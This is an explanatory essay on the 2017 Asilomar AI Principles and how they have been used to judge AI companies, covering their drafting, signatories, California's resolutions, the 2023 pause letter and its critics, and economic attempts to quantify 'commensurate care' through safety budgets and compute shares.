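# The Asilomar AI Principles as a Standard for Judging AI Companies, 2017 to 2026

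## What did the Asilomar AI Principles ask for, and who signed them?

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people ought to research, build and govern artificial intelligence. Participants in a conference at Asilomar, a seaside meeting ground in Pacific Grove, California, agreed on them in January 2017, and the organisers then opened the text for anyone to sign. Some of the people who attended ran AI laboratories, and others would later found them. That gave the principles a second use. In March 2023 an open letter quoted one of them in calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and critics have since asked whether AI companies live up to a text that their own leaders had a hand in. (The principles have nothing to do with a 2026 text of similar name, which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in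 Nuclear and Biological Security*, drew up after a meeting on the same site.)

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, hosted the 2017 meeting. According to TechTarget's *Asilomar AI Principles*, its founders in 2014 included the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and Viktoriya Krakovna, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, as GeekWire reported, and was also a sponsor of the 2017 meeting. FLI therefore had close ties to the industry whose companies it would later grade.

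### The conference and the 90% rule

The meeting was a sequel to one that FLI held in Puerto Rico in 2015. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a workshop for researchers with FLI grants, followed by two and a half days on economics, human-level AI, superintelligence and law. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook spoke on how to create human-level AI, and Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, spoke on superintelligence. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, sat on a panel about technical safety research. Sam Altman, also of OpenAI, and a Google executive sat on a panel about law.

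In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar to set limits on recombinant DNA experiments, and the US National Institutes of Health later attached safety guidelines to the research it funded. The 2017 meeting used the same site and gained some of the earlier meeting's prestige, but no funder or regulator was ready to impose similar guidelines on AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drafted the principles. They first read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps to reduce the list to a set of draft principles, sent the draft to the people who were coming, and revised it heavily after reading their replies. At Asilomar, small groups debated the new draft. Some groups added principles, and in several cases the groups produced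 rival versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of participants.

A threshold like that favours wording that almost nobody in the room objects to, and the people in this room had mixed views. The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, wrote in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that many of the prestigious researchers there were publicly sceptical of superintelligence. He thought most of the drafts were "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch very clever people debate them, though he heard that participants at some tables "did everything short of come to blows". He also wrote that the conference did a great job of making everyone believe that everyone valued safety research, whether or not they really agreed. The conference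 discouraged guests from reporting who had said what, so outsiders cannot tell which laboratory leader pressed for which wording.

Comments from signatories suggest that they could agree on the wording and still disagree considerably. Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a University of Washington computer scientist who signed the principles, told the Future of Life Institute that he agreed with it as a scientist but that it bothered him, because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close and so distracted from job loss and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who also signed, took it as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that.

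### What the text asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three groups. "Research Issues" (1 to 5) covers the goals, funding and culture of the field. "Ethics and Values" (6 to 18) is the longest group and the one closest to ordinary technology policy, with principles on safety, privacy, human control, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons. "Longer-term Issues" (19 to 23) deals with very advanced systems, including those that improve or copy themselves. Five of the 23 come up most often when people later measure developers against the text:

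- Principle 2, Research Funding: money put into AI should come with money for "research on ensuring its beneficial use".
- Principle 5, Race Avoidance: teams that build AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards".
- Principle 20, Importance: advanced AI could bring a profound change in the history of life, and people should plan for it and manage it "with commensurate care and resources".
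- Principle 21, Risks: the risks of AI, above all catastrophic or existential ones, must meet with "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact".
- Principle 23, Common Good: superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals, "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization".

The principles are hard to use as a test of a company because they specify so little. Only Principle 5 identifies who is supposed to act. Principle 2 sets no ratio of safety research to other spending, so a firm that spends billions on computing and employs one safety researcher complies with its literal wording. Principle 21 is one of only three that use the word "must" (the others are 13, on personal data, and 22, on self-improving systems), but it shares with Principle 20 the vague word "commensurate", which made at least one signatory uneasy within months.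 Principle 23 sets a condition on superintelligence, which did not exist, and leaves open who decides which ideals are widely shared. None of the 23 principles contains a deadline, a numerical threshold or the word "company".

The organisers wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that they hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended and signed, told Gizmodo that the drafting was "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity".

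### An early refusal

Bill Hibbard, who had written on the ethics of AI and had been a guest at Puerto Rico in 2015 but not at Asilomar, broadly agreed with the principles' aims but would not sign them. He explained why on 1 February 2017 in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017). He objected that only two principles call for transparency about what AI systems do, and that both are "much too narrow". Principle 7 asks that people be able to find out why a system caused harm, and Principle 8 asks for explanations when a machine takes part in a judicial decision. Hibbard wanted developers to tell everyone the purpose of every advanced AI system and how it works.

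Hibbard's argument rests on the vagueness of the other principles. Principles 10 and 11 call for AI that conforms to human values, but people's interests conflict. Principle 17 calls for respect for the processes that keep a society healthy, but people differ over what a healthy society is. Somebody has to settle those questions in practice. If the public cannot see what the systems are for, it has to trust "technology elites" to settle them fairly, and Hibbard thought history offered many examples of such trust going wrong. He pointed to Volkswagen, which hid its cheating on emissions tests inside trade-secret software.

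Hibbard anticipated the objection that openness would help malicious people build dangerous AI. He answered that data matters more than algorithms, and that governments could detect such projects by their heavy use of computing power and electricity and by their need to gather data from the world. He also expected the objection that openness would make firms and countries lose their competitive edge, but he thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh that.

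The first answer looks optimistic, since a trained model can run on far less hardware than its training took. The complaint about the text is harder to dismiss. Hibbard did not mention that Principle 4 calls for transparency, but it does so only "among researchers and developers of AI", which leaves out the public. People need to see what a company does to know whether it manages its risks with commensurate care, and none of the 23 principles requires the company to show them. His clause also seems unlikely to have won the support of 90% of a room with so many people from Google, Facebook and OpenAI in it.

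### Who signed

More than 800 people had signed the principles when GeekWire covered their release, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2017) reported over 1,500 signatories on 31 January. By mid-2023 the total was 5,720, of whom 1,797 were AI or robotics researchers. FLI's counter showed the same total more than two years later, so the list had stopped growing at about the time people began to use the principles against companies.

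The laboratory leaders who signed clearly include Hassabis and Musk. GeekWire named both at the launch, and the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists both among its prominent signatories, along with Jeff Dean of Google and Tom Gruber of Apple. Early lists also include LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. This is consistent with the institute's 2018 statement that research leaders at Facebook and OpenAI had endorsed the principles.

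Altman, Legg and Amodei all attended the conference, according to Conn, but none of them is among the signatories GeekWire named in 2017 or FLI named in 2018. This doesn't show that they declined to sign, since FLI named only eleven of more than 3,800 signatories. But attendance alone isn't enough evidence to say that Altman or Amodei "signed Asilomar". Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei signed a July 2026 statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development.

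The signatories signed as individuals, so Hassabis's signature did not commit DeepMind or its parent, Alphabet. The 2018 announcement reflects this by crediting the endorsements to research leaders "at" the companies. Others were less careful. Kevin Kiley, a California assemblyman who wanted the state to back the principles, told Techwire that "the heads of AI at Facebook and Google and Apple are signatories". That was accurate, but its force came from the names of companies that had not themselves signed.

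### Principles, commitments and duties

Later disputes about whether companies "broke" the Asilomar principles often depend on what a principle is. A principle states how things ought to be, and signing one expresses agreement with it. If Hassabis's laboratory, DeepMind, later rushes out a product, people can fairly accuse him of inconsistency, but they can't accuse DeepMind of breaking a promise, because it never made one.

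A voluntary commitment is a company's own promise to act in a certain way. For example, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Outsiders can check whether a company published its framework. But no law required these promises, and the usual consequence of breaking one is a bad reputation.

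A legal duty binds a company whether or not it agrees, and someone outside the company can enforce it. Suppose a chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon. Principle 21 holds that efforts to reduce that risk must match its expected impact. A company that announced it would release no model until outside experts had tested it for this risk would be making a commitment. If a statute required the test and let a regulator fine companies that skipped it, that would be a legal duty, the only one of the three that could make a reluctant company act.

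A profession can also enforce its own principles through licensing. Doctors and lawyers have codes of ethics backed by licensing boards that can end a career. In an April 2017 interview, Lin explained that this was hard to copy in AI because the field has no required training or licence, so it isn't clear who would belong to the profession (Conn, 2017, *Patrick Lin Interview*). Although he had signed the Asilomar principles, he warned that people would be in for a rough ride if principles were "our primary line of defense".

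### California's endorsement

The one notable early official endorsement came from the California Legislature, which praised the principles without creating a duty to follow them. Kiley introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 on 5 April 2018. It passed the Assembly in June and the Senate on 30 August, and Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reprints all the principles. In it, the Legislature "expresses its support" for them as guiding values for AI development and related public policy. Its only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies of the resolution to its author.

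The Future of Life Institute announced that California had "unanimously adopted legislation", although the measure was a resolution that changed no law. In the same announcement, the Institute acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". California State Assembly staff later made a similar point in their analysis of a resolution on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, writing that the Blueprint does not "prescribe statutory text".

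In 2023 Assemblyman Josh Hoover introduced a nearly identical resolution. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) shows that it passed the Assembly 74 to 0 on 14 August, went to the Senate's judiciary committee nine days later and got no further. No organisation had registered support or opposition when the Assembly's privacy committee took it up. The committee's analysis mentioned two bills from the same session that would have had legal force, one to create a state Office of Artificial Intelligence and one to regulate automated decision tools. Both had already stalled in the appropriations committees.

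## How did the 2023 pause letter use the principles?

California's legislators praised the principles without asking any company to act on them, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did ask companies to act. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, the most powerful language model then available, eight days earlier.

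Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter with advice from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign it. By contrast, attendees at the 2017 Asilomar conference had argued over the wording of the principles and voted on it.

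### The letter's argument

The letter opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. Two footnotes support this claim. One lists twelve works, including a 2021 paper on large language models whose authors soon objected to its inclusion. The other cites press interviews with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind as evidence that the top laboratories also acknowledged the risk.

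FLI then quoted Principle 20 as the standard developers should meet, and wrote that "this level of planning and management is not happening". To support this, it described laboratories in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. The passage has no footnote, although the whole case against the companies depends on it. FLI did not say how much laboratories spent on safety, what tests they ran, or how much care would have been enough.

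After some questions about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control, FLI wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not settle such matters. It then added a rule of its own, that people should develop powerful AI "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. This is much stricter than Principle 20, which a developer can satisfy by taking care in proportion to the stakes. The new rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to wait until there are good grounds for confidence in the result. The call for a pause, introduced by "therefore", comes after this rule and a quotation from OpenAI, several sentences after Principle 20.

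FLI wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the developers would not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, the letter cites the OECD's AI Principles as an example of "ample legal precedent" for that demand. Those principles are a recommendation to governments and have no legal force, so the footnote blurs the difference between a principle and a legal duty.

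### Principle 20 in its new setting

FLI copied all 26 words of Principle 20 exactly but left out its number and title, "Importance". It attributed the sentence only to the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar AI Principles.

The pause letter applied Principle 20's phrase "advanced AI" to the next models after GPT-4. In the 2017 text of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the principle is listed under "Longer-term Issues", straight after one that begins by noting the lack of consensus about future capabilities. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a law professor who signed the principles in 2017, told FLI that AI would bring profound change "even before it is 'advanced'". She supported planning for all of AI's growth, but her remark shows that a signer could take "advanced AI" to mean something still to come. To apply the phrase to the next models, FLI relied on the claim that current systems were becoming "human-competitive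 at general tasks", for which it cited OpenAI's own technical report and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

FLI also never mentioned that Hassabis had signed the principles, though it cited the interview with him one sentence before it quoted the principle. Mentioning his signature would have made the quotation more pointed.

Two other principles would have suited the accusation at least as well. Principle 21 covers "risks posed by AI systems", advanced or not, and uses "must" where Principle 20 uses "should". Citing it would have spared FLI the need to argue that GPT-4's successors counted as advanced AI. Principle 5, on race avoidance, is very close to FLI's complaint, and a jointly agreed pause would be one form of the cooperation that principle calls for. FLI cited neither and did not explain why. Perhaps Principle 20 reads best at the start of a public letter.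 The mention of "existential risks" in Principle 21 might also have put off signers who cared more about misinformation or jobs.

### OpenAI's own words

The letter also quotes OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 statement of how the company meant to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI supported independent audits before the release of new systems. It added that "at some point, it may be important" for outsiders to review a system before training starts, and for the leading developers to agree to slow the growth in the computing power they use. FLI quoted that sentence and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

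The appeal to OpenAI's own statement had advantages over the appeal to Principle 20. OpenAI could not dismiss the statement as someone else's words or an employee's private opinion. The statement was also only a month old, while Principle 20 was six years old, and it identified particular actions where Principle 20 mentions only "care and resources". A company accused of violating Principle 20 can reply that it already takes commensurate care. OpenAI could reply to FLI only that the time for those actions had not yet come, and it would then have to explain what it was waiting for.

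But OpenAI had hedged with "at some point" and "may", and had given no test for when that point would arrive. It had acknowledged only that a need might arise, which falls short of a voluntary commitment. The quoted actions were also less than the pause FLI demanded. If OpenAI had conceded that the time had come, it would have had to get an independent review and negotiate a limit on the growth of computing power, but it could have kept training larger models under both.

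Other sentences in the same statement would have helped FLI more. OpenAI wrote that coordination among developers to slow down at critical junctures "will likely be important", and that the company would "operate as if these risks are existential". FLI could have connected the second phrase directly to Principle 21.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had attended the 2017 conference, compared the statement to an imaginary one in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Such a promise means little if the company decides when the threat has become real. FLI tried to take that decision away from OpenAI by announcing that the point had come, but it had no way to make OpenAI agree.

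### Who signed in 2017 and in 2023

The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023 and 31,810 on a later count, more than five times the total for the principles. Musk, Bengio, Tom Gruber and Roman Yampolskiy signed both. The letter's signers also included some heads of AI companies, but not of the companies then training the largest models. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018. Other company heads who signed included Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which made image generators, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a small laboratory.

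Three laboratory leaders who had signed the principles stayed off the letter:

- **Demis Hassabis** is not on FLI's list of prominent signatories, which does have three DeepMind researchers on it, one of them FLI's co-founder Victoria Krakovna. FLI would hardly have left out the head of their laboratory. He seems to have made no public comment on the letter.
- **Ilya Sutskever** was at OpenAI, and no one from OpenAI had signed when Yao (2023), in *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of 'Powerful' AI*, went through the names on 30 March.
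- **Yann LeCun**, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, tweeted: "I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise." He later deleted the tweet.

Altman is not a known signatory of the principles. His name appeared briefly on the pause letter and was then removed, as *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) reported. The signature may not have been genuine. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the false signatures included those of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The Future of Life Institute explained that someone had shared the letter on social media before its release, and that people had maliciously added names. At an MIT event in April, Altman said that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

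On 30 May, Altman and Hassabis did sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the 22-word statement hardly had more nuance than the letter Altman had criticised. Hassabis had now signed two general statements of concern, in 2017 and 2023, but not the pause letter, the only one of the three texts that called on his laboratory to stop doing something. The signatures alone can't show whether he was avoiding a constraint on his laboratory or took the danger seriously and thought a pause was the wrong remedy.

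Signatures are poor evidence even of agreement with the letter. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students, emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand said that "obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this". The sample is small and covers only signers who chose to reply. But Musk, the most famous signatory, also said he had never expected the laboratories to comply, as Mollman (2023) reported in June 2023 in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*.

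If people could sign a one-page letter without believing in its central demand, a signature under a list of 23 principles is weak evidence of what someone thought about the twentieth principle. The votes on each principle at Asilomar would be better evidence, but outsiders can't tell how a particular laboratory head voted.

### The dispute over the framing

Some of the angriest critics were people whom FLI had cited in its support. The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper, widely known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The title refers to the idea that a language model strings together likely words without understanding them. In a post that ForkLog reproduced, Gebru complained that FLI had cited the paper in a sentence claiming that language models have "human-competitive intelligence", when one of the paper's main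 points was that such claims do harm.

The four published a joint reply on 31 March. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic from real media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. According to the summary of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted priorities that suited FLI's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major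 donor to FLI.

Their complaint also applies to FLI's choice of Principle 20, which describes AI bringing about a profound change without identifying who is responsible for it. Principle 9 calls the designers and builders of advanced AI "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use. Under Principle 15, people should share the prosperity that AI creates. FLI could have quoted either to support its questions about propaganda and jobs, which would have partly addressed the critics' complaint.

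The Future of Life Institute replied to the charge of hype by noting that many commercial laboratories were openly trying to build AGI and that no law of nature ruled it out. It conceded that "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," but said that if not, the implications were profound. It answered "Absolutely not" to the charge that it ignored present harms, listing discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of power among its concerns, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. These are reasonable answers to a general accusation of neglect, but they do not address Gebru's particular complaint, since the FAQ does not mention the disputed citation.

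Several people, including the psychologist Gary Marcus, asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Marcus had signed anyway because he agreed with the spirit of the letter. FLI answered that the amount of training computation was a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above "some threshold". It did not propose a number, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it had used to train GPT-4. Outsiders could not have checked whether companies were staying below GPT-4's level unless the companies opened their records.

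LeCun objected to the pause on different grounds, calling the idea of delaying research "a new wave of obscurantism" in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation with Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI. He wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. He expected machines to match or surpass human intelligence within decades, but thought it premature to discuss their safety before anyone had a blueprint, comparing this to designing seatbelts before cars existed. Ng saw little use in a six-month delay because he expected AGI to take perhaps 30 to 50 years, though AI has since advanced much faster than he expected.

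LeCun's distinction between research and products supports his objection less than he supposed. In the same conversation he said that OpenAI had become a product development company, and that whether to stop product development was "a question". By his own description, then, the letter was largely about products. He still disagreed with FLI about timing, since he wanted governments to intervene when a product endangers the public and FLI wanted a check before training began.

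Ng also rejected the precedent that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited in its FAQ, the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. The FAQ did not mention FLI's own 2017 principles. Ng thought the 1975 containment rules were sensible because an engineered germ could escape and nobody could recall it. He saw no realistic risk that AI would escape, and governments could order companies to shut down their servers. The 1975 meeting was good evidence that scientists can agree to halt their own work, but weaker evidence that rival companies would. Ng did not believe a pause was workable in such a competitive business unless governments imposed it, which he opposed.

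### Does endorsing Principle 20 commit a signer to a pause?

Hassabis endorsed Principle 20 but did not sign the letter. That was inconsistent only if the principle, together with facts he accepted, implies that labs should pause.

Under Principle 20, the care people take over AI should match the scale of the change it may bring. A signer who agrees that the care falls short could support either taking more care or holding the technology back until the care catches up. The principle gives no reason to choose one over the other, so the argument for holding back has to come from elsewhere.

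FLI thought competition kept laboratories from meeting the principles. A laboratory that spends longer on testing falls behind one that doesn't, so all of them may fall short of a standard that all their leaders endorse. If they pause together, none falls behind the others by pausing. FLI believed that the laboratories wanted to pause but felt pressure to continue. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan, who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that companies were unlikely to stop, partly because they did not trust one another to do the same.

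The lack of agreed safety protocols adds to the case. Simeon Campos, who ran the AI safety startup SaferAI, told Perrigo that nobody can manage the risks of systems whose inventors don't know how they work or what they can do. If Campos was right, spending more on the existing methods would not have met the standard, because under Principle 20 people should manage advanced AI as well as plan for it.

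A signer could resist in several ways, one of which was to say that current care was already commensurate. According to Curto News, Altman agreed that safety work had to grow along with capabilities, and cited GPT-4's external audits and safety checks. Those measures show that OpenAI took some care, but not that the care was commensurate, and OpenAI had itself written that its decisions would need "much more caution than society usually applies to new technologies". A signer could also say, as LeCun did, that truly advanced AI was still far off and required little care for now. This is consistent with Principle 20, but it depends on the forecast being right.

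The best reply to the letter accepts that AI is being developed with too little care but denies that a pause would help. OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which suggests that a pause in training might slow safety research too. Ng wanted to put more effort into safety while continuing to build AI. Neither explained how one company can slow down for safety while its rivals do not, which anyone making this argument still needs to do.

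Principle 20 therefore commits a signer to taking a position on whether present care is enough, and to supporting some remedy if it isn't, though not necessarily a pause. Principle 5 would have been more demanding for the laboratory heads, because it calls for joint action, which a company cannot take alone. After Hassabis ranked the danger with nuclear war in May 2023, he could no longer argue that a modest amount of care was commensurate with it.

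## Can "commensurate care and resources" be measured?

To judge whether present care is enough, a signer of Principle 20 has to compare it with what is at stake. In theory, someone could measure the danger and the effort on one scale, perhaps in dollars. The 2017 text doesn't provide such a scale, but economists have since worked out a few.

Principle 20 ties care and resources to the size of the change that advanced AI "could" bring, however unlikely that change may be, while Principle 21 ties effort to a risk's "expected impact." In statistics, an expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a 1% chance of losing $100 trillion is an expected loss of $1 trillion. The people who voted in 2017 may not have had this statistical sense in mind, but it makes Principle 21 easier to quantify than Principle 20. It also makes Principle 21 more lenient for a signer who thinks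 a catastrophe very improbable.

### Two readings, with numbers

If "commensurate" means proportional, a company's effort should rise in step with expected harm, which is the probability of a catastrophe times the loss it would cause. A company that comes to think a catastrophe twice as likely should double its effort. Most people would probably understand the word this way, but this reading doesn't specify the ratio of effort to expected harm. One signer could think it right to spend a tenth of the expected harm and another a ten-thousandth, and both would be spending in proportion. An evaluator can therefore use this reading to judge how a company responds to news about risk, but not whether it started at the right level.

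On a marginal reading of "commensurate", a company keeps spending until the next dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm, which is the ordinary rule of cost-benefit analysis. Calculating that budget requires knowing how much risk each dollar removes.

An invented example shows how the readings differ. Suppose that spending s cuts the probability of catastrophe from p to p·exp(−s/k), where k measures how expensive safety is. Each additional k dollars cuts the remaining risk to about 37% of what it was. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, the company's spending and the remaining expected harm add up to s + pL·exp(−s/k). That sum is smallest where (pL/k)·exp(−s/k) = 1, which gives s = k·ln(pL/k). If pL is no greater than k, the best budget is zero, because even the first dollar prevents at most a dollar of harm. The table sets L at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output,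 and k at $10 billion. The proportional column uses an arbitrary ratio of 1%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm | Proportional budget | Marginal budget | Risk left after the marginal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $46 billion | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | $23 billion | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | $10 billion | $100 million | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.001% | $1 billion | $10 million | 0 | 0.001% |

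If one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 0.1%, their estimates differ tenfold but their marginal budgets differ only twofold. Both would spend until the remaining risk is 0.01%, the point at which further spending stops paying for itself. Much of the public quarrel over the probability of doom would therefore matter less to a company's budget than it seems to.

That reassurance doesn't hold for the lowest risk estimates in the table. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% or less can sign Principle 21 in good faith, do the calculation and conclude that they should spend nothing. Under the proportional reading, the same person should still spend something, though the amount may be trivial for a company that spends billions on computing.

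Disagreement about k can be a bigger problem than disagreement about p. If safety work is a tenth as effective, so that k is $100 billion, someone who puts p at 1% should spend $230 billion, five times as much as before, while the budget of someone who puts it at 0.1% should fall to zero.

The result also depends on whose loss counts. If a company worth $1 trillion considers only its own survival, L is $1 trillion, and with k back at $10 billion the company should spend nothing when the risk is 1%. Principle 21 does not specify whom the impact must affect to count, although it would be strange to read a principle about existential risk as a rule for protecting shareholders.

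Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their result to the control of AI agents. The budgets in the table are also below this limit. At 1%, $46 billion is under 5% of the expected harm, and at 0.1%, $23 billion is 23% of it. But an upper limit is little help in judging AI companies, because their critics accuse them of spending too little.

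### What economists have estimated

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the marginal reading to the whole United States. Jones, a Stanford economist, used the same kind of curve as the example above, except that some of the risk remains however much people spend. The baseline assumes a 1% chance of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones valued an American life at $10 million, similar to the figures US agencies use in safety policy, and gave no weight to future generations.

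In the baseline case, the optimal spending was 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. It was 8.3% at half the risk and 23.2% at twice the risk, so quadrupling the risk less than tripled the spending. Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges. The optimum averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those that combined a low risk with weak tools for reducing it. The optimum is also zero when the risk is 0.1% and the other baseline inputs are unchanged.

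Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached a similar order of magnitude by estimating how much a benevolent planner would pay to eliminate the risk. Even at a 1% probability, which they use to model the low estimates they attribute to Yann LeCun, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year. They put actual spending on AI safety at close to zero percent of world GDP and call the underinvestment colossal. But the 10% is what the planner would pay to remove all of the risk with certainty, which no one can buy, so it shows how much the risk matters but not how much of it money can remove.

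Both calculations estimate what a society should spend, and neither assigns a share to Google or OpenAI. Jones notes that the laboratories don't bear the huge costs they impose on others. A company could accept every number in the paper and still argue that governments should pay.

A sceptic can also argue for a small budget without claiming that the risk is tiny. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one such argument formally. It holds that AI can threaten humanity only through human frailty, that society already has other reasons to spend on reducing that frailty, and that there is therefore little need for significant resources aimed at AI takeover. The last step is doubtful because spending for other reasons, though it may well lower the risk, could fall far short of what the risk of takeover alone would justify.

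### Computing power

Since nobody knows p or k with any confidence, people who judge companies use things they can count instead. The share of computing power that a company devotes to safety is the most discussed, and a figure is now available for one company. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and where its computing power goes. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power that the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

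*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the second quarter of 2026 as $5.56 billion, quoting the registration statement the company filed in October for its stock market listing. Six percent of that would be roughly $330 million a quarter, or $1.3 billion a year. Spending on safety computing must be lower, because some of the $5.56 billion pays for serving customers, but salaries would be extra.

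Proposed targets are mostly much higher. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI had promised one safety programme a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested a legal minimum in *How to pace the US frontier*. The minimum would start at about 5% of a company's computing power and rise to perhaps 25%.

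These percentages are shares of different totals, so Anthropic's 6% of research computing would not necessarily meet a 5% minimum on all computing. Companies also seem reluctant to accept any number. Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that promised monitoring, independent audits and oversight by board committees, but Gan points out that it sets aside no computing power for safety.

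The 6% figure is a rough estimate because, as Gan notes, it rests on best-effort labels for a single week. It may also understate the work, since safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. Anthropic made the same point and warned against reading the share as a measure of its total effort, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

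A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture, and expects companies to know far more about the mixture than a regulator could. It proposes making companies publish the code and results of everything that counts towards the minimum, with a few exceptions. A company that used the allocation to improve its products would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals. But companies might keep their most advanced methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant to their most advanced models.

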